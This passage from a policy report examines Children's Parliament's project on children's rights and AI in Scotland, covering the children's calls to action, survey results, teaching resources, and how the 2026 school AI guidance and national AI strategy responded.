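| AI in education | 7. AI may not understand how neurodivergent children learn. Those who choose systems for schools must consider this, and the systems must include all children. | 2, 23, 28 |
| | 8. Teachers can use AI to make learning fun, and should have support to use it appropriately. | 28, 29 |
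| | 9. AI should support teachers and not replace them, because teachers understand children's feelings. | 3, 29 |
| Learning about AI | 10. AI should be in the curriculum. | 28, 29 |
| | 11. More children should know about AI, so that they understand what is happening when they use it and can keep themselves safe. | 17, 29 |
| | 12. Teachers should learn about AI and children's rights. | 28, 29 |

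The children were not against AI and did not call for a ban. The fifth call also allows for the disagreement in Stirling, since a child who is happy to share data can say yes. Half of the calls are about schools, which are devolved, while the fourth and fifth are about data protection, which is reserved. Part of the fourth is a request for a rule that UK law already contains.

### The two surveys

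Children's Parliament also ran national surveys of 1,269 children aged 8 to 14 in 2023 and 507 school staff in May and June 2024. Most of the results below come from the survey page of Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*. The 13% figure comes from a blog post by project officer Sandra Rabbow (Rabbow, in *A.I Teaching pack*).

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
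| Children | How much do you know about AI? | 57% only a bit, 21% nothing |
| Children | Do you learn about AI in school? | 61% no, 13% yes |
| Children | Is it important for children, including younger ones, to know about AI? | 56% yes |
| Children | Would you like a say in how AI is used in Scotland? | 32% yes, 36% unsure |
| School staff | How confident are you about addressing AI with pupils? | 71% had no or low confidence |
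| School staff | Have you received guidance on using AI? | 79% no |
| School staff | Have you used any resources for teaching children about AI? | 93% no |
| School staff | Have you used AI tools in class with children? | At least 45% yes |
| School staff | Do you use AI to manage your workload outside class? | 11% yes |
| School staff | Would you be more likely to use AI resources that covered children's rights? | 60% yes |

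The staff results show that schools had started using AI before most staff had received guidance on it. Since 79% had received none and at least 45% had used AI in class, at least 24% had used it with children without guidance.

The children's results are less reliable as a picture of children across Scotland. Organisations shared the survey through open invitations, such as YouthLink Scotland's *Children's Parliament Artificial Intelligence Survey*, and children filled it in with support from school staff. Schools interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, so children elsewhere may have known even less.

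### The teaching pack and the course for adults

Stage 3 responded to the calls for education and to the staff survey, in which staff most often asked for lesson plans and explanatory videos for children. In June 2025, Children's Parliament launched the *Children's Rights and AI Teaching Pack*, which contains six lessons for the last three years of primary school. Pupils do not need a computer or tablet. They play the cat flap game to learn about biased data, and sort personal information by how private they want it to be. In the last lesson, they decide what they would like to change and raise it with an adult who has the power to act, such as their headteacher. Children in Edinburgh and Dundee wrote and animated four videos for the pack, and a group of teachers commented on a draft.

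Children's Parliament's online course, *Why Children's Rights Matter in AI*, is for adults who develop AI or make decisions about it. Its five short modules cover the UNCRC, how to take a children's rights approach, how AI affects children, and the calls to action.

In the first six months, people downloaded the pack's resources 4,722 times and opened the course 812 times, according to Children's Parliament. A teacher may download several files and use none of them, so these figures do not show how many classes had the lessons. Because the charity concentrated on resources, it did not meet its original aim of creating a lasting channel for children's views.

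### How many children took part

The number of children varies between documents. Children's Parliament gives a total of 140, of whom 116 took part in the main investigation in the four classes. There were 87 in stage 1 and 93 in stage 2. If the 116 includes everyone from either stage, 64 children took part in both, so the membership of the classes changed a fair amount over the two years, although the final report calls them "the same four classes". Most of the Shetland class was new in the second year. The 24 children outside the main investigation presumably joined in stage 3 to make the videos.

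The Scottish Government's CRWIA cites the 2024 report and summarises findings from stage 2, but it gives the number and ages of the children from stage 1 (87 children aged 7 to 11). The "100 children" in the Children's Parliament leaflet *Calls to Action* appears to be a rounded figure.

### How the method may have shaped the answers

The long preparation made a difference, because children who know nothing about training data cannot say whether a company should train AI on their data. The newcomers in Shetland mostly talked about passwords and strangers, while Children's Parliament saw more concern about how companies use data among classes in their second year. The comparison is rough because the classes had different themes. Many children in Glasgow also found it hard to separate what they did online from what companies did with their data.

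Preparation also gave adults more chances to influence the children. In stage 1 nearly all the children thought children should be involved in decisions about AI, while in the national survey only 32% wanted a say. Children may well want more of a say once they understand what is at stake, which is how Children's Parliament interpreted the survey, but these children had also spent months with an organisation that exists to promote participation. Fairness and bias "emerged" as a theme after the adults had set a mission on whether AI systems are fair, and the children were worried about bias after hearing about it from the adults. Staff said they tried to balance frightening media coverage by introducing systems that aimed to improve children's lives.

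The children did more than repeat their lessons. They kept talking about AI taking over even though the staff tried to be balanced, and the point about a new illness was a good objection to a system the visitors wanted to build. The broad findings, such as the wish for human teachers and for control over data, deserve more weight than the exact wording of the calls, because they appeared in several schools and activities. The Investigators settled the wording in sessions that adults ran.

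The choice of partners probably made the encounters friendlier than usual. The Scottish AI Alliance's call for partners, *Children & AI*, required organisations to believe in Article 12 and commit to acting on children's ideas where possible. Children's Parliament acknowledged that the partners had selected themselves and had all worked with children before. None of them ran the big video and gaming platforms that the children kept mentioning, such as YouTube and Roblox, so the project could not test how such a company would respond to a child who asked it to collect less data.

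All the workshops took place with mainstream schools. In its final report, Children's Parliament called for further work with children who are in special or residential schools, are educated at home or often miss school. This gap matters most for the seventh call, because the children whom a school system serves worst may not be in a mainstream class. The workshops also left out teenagers.

The other limit is the project's timing. Rabbow notes that ChatGPT had not come out when the project began in 2022, and the early sessions were largely about recommendations, predictions and facial recognition. Chatbots were common by the spring of 2024, but none of the 12 calls mentions them, AI companions or AI-generated images, though the call on training data does apply to them. Children's Parliament and the Turing Institute began to address these newer uses of AI in autumn 2024 with a separate study,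 funded by the LEGO Group and described on Children's Parliament's project page for *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*. Children in Dundee and Edinburgh could use generative AI or ordinary art materials to make creative work about their identities.

By 2025, older learners already faced different questions about AI. When SQA, the exams body, surveyed school and college learners that year, 62% said they were likely to avoid AI so that nobody would think they were cheating. Public bodies that want to know what younger children think of chatbots will need to ask them again. During stage 1, a ten-year-old in Stirling recommended that "children need to have their say every year, or even more often".

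## What has changed in policy and in schools?

The children's work has had its clearest effect in schools. In March 2026 the Scottish Government published its first national guidance on AI in schools, after revising the draft in response to comments from Children's Parliament and the Children and Young People's Commissioner. Ministers launched a new national AI strategy in the same week, but children's rights are much less prominent in it than in the 2021 strategy.

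### The school AI guidance

The Scottish Government's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, began with an agreement at a summit in Reykjavik in March 2025. The education secretary and the Educational Institute of Scotland (EIS), a teaching union, agreed to work towards national guidelines, starting from the OECD's guidelines on AI in education. In its foreword to the guidance, the EIS wrote that teachers had "largely had to work out AI for themselves", as the 2024 staff survey had also suggested.

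Schools that use AI must follow five principles: they must protect the safety and privacy of pupils and staff, treat pupils fairly, serve the aims of the curriculum, preserve human contact and support teachers. The Scottish Government also applies Article 3 of the UNCRC, on the best interests of the child, to decisions about whether and how to use AI. Schools and councils must consult pupils when they update their technology policies, and must not let AI make decisions for teachers.

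Under the guidance, AI must "support and enhance, rather than replace, human-centred teaching and learning". This closely resembles the children's ninth call, that AI should support teachers and not replace them, and Children's Parliament says the children's work directly influenced the wording. It may have, but the EIS wanted much the same thing for its own reasons, and the guidance also rules out using AI to monitor teachers' performance, which the children did not call for. The government's record of how it revised the draft is better evidence of the children's influence.

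The guidance is non-statutory. The Scottish Government's news release *AI guidance for schools* explained that AI in education is changing quickly and that councils need flexibility to develop their own policies. A school could ignore the guidance without breaking the law, although its council would still have data protection duties and, for relevant functions, the compatibility duty.

The most practical part for teachers is a checklist of six questions to answer before using an AI tool in a lesson. If any answer is "no" or "don't know", the teacher should avoid the tool. One question is whether the tool upholds children's rights. Taken literally, this would rule out a lot of software, because the Scottish Government concedes that many AI tools used in education "have not been developed with a children's rights perspective". It does not explain how a teacher could check whether a tool meets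 this standard. It wants someone to evaluate these products and the companies behind them, but does not name a body to do it. Most teachers will probably rely on their council's approval of a tool, which is another item on the checklist.

### How officials assessed the effect on children

The government classed the guidance as a strategic decision about children's rights, so ministers had to publish a CRWIA. Drafting began in June 2025. According to the Scottish Government, officials first contacted its CRWIA team about the assessment on 12 November 2025 and signed it off on 23 January 2026. By then a full draft was already out for comment. The assessment could still improve the text, but it came too late to have much effect on basic choices, such as leaving each council to decide which tools to allow.

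Officials drew on four pieces of research: the Children's Parliament report, a project with over 200 secondary pupils, University of Edinburgh workshops with 22 young people, and an audit of five AI tools. They also had notes from discussion groups in autumn 2025 with 70 people aged 7 to 25, which were mainly about qualifications and assessment. The older pupils in the Edinburgh workshops raised points missing from the 12 calls. They disliked AI systems that imitate human friendliness, and wanted to be able to opt out without falling behind. The Scottish Government does not list any session in which children commented on the draft guidance itself, though organisations commented on their behalf.

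Children's Parliament asked for teacher training, a say for pupils in how their class uses AI, more information about the environmental impact of generative AI, and more emphasis on the UNCRC's place in Scots law. The Commissioner wanted clearer references to children's rights and was concerned about the risks of AI tools, including chatbots, and about the wider classroom use that the draft suggested. The Commissioner also asked the government to mention how AI companies affect human rights.

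Officials accepted much of this. They strengthened the references to the UNCRC, stated explicitly that schools should consult pupils and give them child-friendly information, and said teachers should have support to understand emerging risks. They added material on the environment and on the importance children place on human contact. Their list of changes includes nothing on AI companies' effect on human rights.

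Some of the changes are weaker than they sound. Officials added the question "What if a child objects to using AI in their learning?", but the answer is only that the school should take the concern seriously and follow its usual policy. Teachers can decide not to use AI in their own practice, but pupils have no equivalent right to refuse. The guidance reports that young people are worried about AI's environmental harm but gives schools no advice on reducing it.

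The change on chatbots is the least convincing. Officials removed references to them because of the Commissioner's concerns and emerging evidence of problems. However, the Scottish Government still gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples of generative AI, and its list of acceptable uses for pupils includes asking AI to explain an idea, comment on a draft or help practise a language. Pupils would normally use a chatbot for all of these. Removing the word doesn't remove these uses, and it makes it harder to give teachers a specific warning about chatbots.

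### The finding of no negative impact

The Scottish Government concluded that the guidance would have a positive effect on children's rights and that "No negative impacts have been identified." One of its own sources, an audit by Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, makes this hard to accept without more explanation. The researchers assessed five generative AI tools used in UK education against the UNCRC. They found that each tool could help children learn, but also found poor transparency, unclear data practices and commercial exploitation, including from adult websites. Developers had mostly left children out of designing and evaluating the tools.

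Officials treated these risks as a reason to have guidance. That is reasonable, because they were assessing the guidance and not the tools, and pupils in many schools were already using AI. A teacher who followed the checklist strictly would also have to reject any tool with unclear data practices. But the officials' conclusion depends on the guidance making schools more careful. The guidance could also make schools more willing to use AI, since it lists many acceptable uses and the government supports an "ethical approach" to AI in schools. Officials did not compare the two effects.

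The CRWIA form includes a question on whether any negative impact could be serious enough to be incompatible with the UNCRC requirements. Officials answered "N/A" because they had found no negative impact, so they never examined whether a school could follow the guidance and still breach a child's rights. The form has smaller signs of haste too. Officials listed Article 36, on exploitation, under both positive and neutral impacts, and marked the "Healthy" indicator as not applicable before explaining how the guidance would help children make healthy choices.

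The audit came from the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation and the Digital Futures for Children research centre. In *Better EdTech Futures*, 5Rights welcomed the audit's use in the CRWIA, and Atabey said AI in education was affecting children's rights across the UK "but not equally". Leaving policy to each council is unlikely to make the effects more equal within Scotland.

### Lessons about AI

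Children's Parliament had an earlier chance to influence what schools teach when it joined a working group in August 2024 with the University of Edinburgh, SQA, Education Scotland (the national education agency) and the Scottish Government to write a curriculum framework for AI. The framework was launched in May 2025 and has children's rights as a founding principle. Kanwal (2025), in *How Scottish schools are being equipped for AI-based learning*, introduced it as a framework claimed to be the first in the world centred on children's rights.

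Judy Robertson, the Edinburgh professor who worked on the framework, credits Rabbow, of Children's Parliament, with campaigning to make children's rights prominent. Her statement appears only in the project's final report, but she was well placed to know. The framework does not yet determine what pupils learn. HMC, an association of independent school heads, describes it as a draft, and schools can choose whether to use it.

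The children's tenth call was to include AI in the curriculum, which depends on the Curriculum Improvement Cycle, a national review led by Education Scotland. Clare Hicks, the government's director for education reform, told Children's Parliament that work "continues" to include AI and that the review is considering what children need to know. The Scottish Government expects AI to become more common in lessons as the curriculum changes, but gives no date.

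Teachers can already use the project's teaching pack. The Scottish Government recommends it in the school AI guidance, and the *Guidelines & Documentation* page on Glow, Scotland's online schools platform, includes the project among its AI documents. The work has therefore reached schools through official channels, but neither source shows how many pupils have had the lessons. UNICEF's guidance is missing from the government's list of resources, despite the 2021 promise to adopt it.

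### Research in Glasgow and Australia

The Glasgow team that met the class near Stirling has changed how it involves the public. Isla Birnie, a research manager at the University of Glasgow, says her colleagues had planned to set up a group of children to advise on research into childhood brain conditions. After the workshops, they began working with the Royal Hospital for Children on a larger group that would cover several research areas and recruit children and parents from across Glasgow and the west of Scotland. They also plan to use role play and explain research more simply.

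Edmond Ho, who works on the system for detecting seizures in babies, says the children's views on trust encouraged his team to plan more workshops with patients and families, particularly disadvantaged ones. He does not say that the children changed the software's design. In 2025 the team won two grants for its research on infant movement.

Researchers in Australia are trying to repeat the project. The directors of Digital Child, a research centre run by six universities, visited Children's Parliament in May 2024. Gregory Metcalfe, who led the Scottish project, later advised them on workshops, fieldwork and analysis, and they decided to start sooner than planned. Their 2026 study, *A Digital Child Parliament*, uses materials from Scotland.

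The only evidence for the changes in Glasgow and Australia is the final report by Children's Parliament. The researchers' statements in it are specific enough to be credible, but a charity reporting on its own impact has little reason to print less favourable ones. The charity also claims in the report that no earlier project anywhere had explored AI and children's rights in this depth with children in such a central role.

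### Progress on the 12 calls

The table compares the calls with what public bodies and the project's partners had done by the spring of 2026.

| Calls to action | What they have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Involve children in decisions about AI and in developing it | The government tells schools and councils to consult pupils | A lasting role for children in national AI policy |
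| 3. Protect children's rights | Teachers should avoid tools that do not uphold rights | A named body to evaluate tools |
| 4–5. Limit companies' use of data, and ask children before training AI on it | The guidance explains existing data protection law | New rules for companies, or a duty to ask children |
| 6 and 11. Give children information and teach more of them about AI | Schools should provide age-appropriate information, and the teaching pack is free | Evidence of how many children have benefited |
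| 7. Include neurodivergent children | Schools should seek pupils' views on tools for additional support needs | Specific advice on neurodivergent pupils |
| 8 and 12. Support teachers and teach them about AI and rights | Teachers have examples, free resources and a planned AI hub | Required training |
| 9. Support teachers and do not replace them | This is a principle of the guidance | Legal force |
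| 10. Put AI in the curriculum | A draft framework exists and a review is under way | A final decision |

The children wanted companies to ask children before training AI on their data. The Scottish Government, however, tells councils that consent is "rarely appropriate" as a public authority's legal basis for using data. It says they should find another basis and sign a contract under which the supplier acts only on their instructions. Such a contract should stop a supplier from training its own models on pupils' data without permission, but that permission would come from the council, not the child.

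### The 2026–2031 AI strategy

The 2021 strategy had two sets of guiding principles, one from the OECD and one from UNICEF. The main chapters of the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* kept only the OECD's. Ministers reaffirmed their commitment to these and said they would press the UK Government to put them into law. The foreword, the case for change, the action plan and the footnotes do not mention the UNICEF guidance or the UNCRC. Ministers did not withdraw the 2021 promise, but nothing in the action plan would carry it out.

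The strategy probably differs from the school guidance because different ministers were responsible. The education secretary introduced the guidance, while the deputy first minister, who was responsible for the economy, introduced the strategy with the business minister. *Scotland Unveils National AI Strategy to Drive Growth, Skills, and Responsible Innovation* (Werner, 2026) reported the strategy's launch on 23 March, two days before Holyrood published *Schools given new guidance of use of AI in the classroom* (2026).

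The strategy's purpose is "responsible and inclusive growth", and it treats young people mainly as learners who will need skills. One of its outcomes for 2031 is "Prepared young people". The Scottish Government set ten priority actions to complete by the end of March 2027, and none is specifically about children. Ministers listed risks including gender inequality, job changes and pressure on the electricity supply, but not harm to children.

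Children also seem to have had little part in writing it. The Scottish Government thanks businesses, universities, public agencies and over 100 workshop participants, but names no children or children's organisations. The six members of its advisory group came from companies and universities. Third sector organisations attended the workshops, so a children's charity may have been among them, but that would fall well short of the 2021 promise to "specifically seek out" children.

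The Scottish Government did not include a CRWIA among the strategy's supporting documents. Ministers said they would assess the effects on human rights and equality as they developed individual policies. Waiting may be sensible for plans with few details, but the strategy covers AI in health, social care and other public services that children use. If non-statutory advice to schools was a strategic decision that needed a CRWIA, it is hard to see why the strategy did not need one.

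The government's planned work on AI could still address children's rights. By 2027 the government is due to report on whether devolved areas need extra safeguards against AI, and to introduce a framework for its safe use in health and social care. It also intends to update the action plan in 2027 and 2029. Ministers published the strategy weeks before the election of 7 May 2026, so most of this work fell to the next government.

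The Scottish AI Alliance has no stated role in the new arrangements. A programme called AI Scotland will deliver the strategy, and the Scottish Government names The Data Lab, the trade body ScotlandIS and the enterprise agencies as partners. The Scottish AI Alliance (2026) described its work in the past tense in a report covering 2021 to 2026, which suggests the Alliance ended with the strategy it was set up to deliver.

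The Scottish AI Register, one of the Alliance's achievements, could help children in future. This public website, launched in 2023, describes what AI systems in public bodies do, what data they use and how people can challenge their decisions. The Scottish Government and its core agencies have had to use it since 2024, and it has just over 20 entries. Councils, which run most schools, do not have to use it, so pupils cannot rely on it to find out which AI tools their school uses.

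### A permanent way for children to be heard

In its final report, Children's Parliament gives two reasons for not creating the lasting channel it had planned. It chose to spend the last stage on teaching materials, which schools lacked. It also reports "a reluctance to commit to formal pathways" into policy and design among adults, even those who agreed that hearing from children was important.

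These explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. Another grant could solve the problem if it were only a lack of money and time. But if public bodies did not want to commit themselves, a charity could not create a permanent channel even with more funding, because somebody in government would have to agree to listen and respond. In line with this, the charity wants a named institution to take responsibility, with long-term funding, and children's views to become part of existing policy, regulation and oversight.

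The discussion groups that officials used for the CRWIA show that something similar is possible. The government commissioned four organisations, including Children's Parliament, to run the groups as part of its education reforms, and the third round took place in autumn 2025. The groups gave officials repeated contact with children and young people, but the agenda came from the reforms, and AI was a side issue.

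The official replies in the final report are friendly but do not mention a permanent channel for children. Corine van der Schans, who works on AI policy for the Scottish Government, wrote that it "fully supports the calls to action", and Hicks described the work on the curriculum. The Scottish Government is setting up an Expert Advisory Board to guide AI Scotland, with places for AI champions, business leaders and technical experts.
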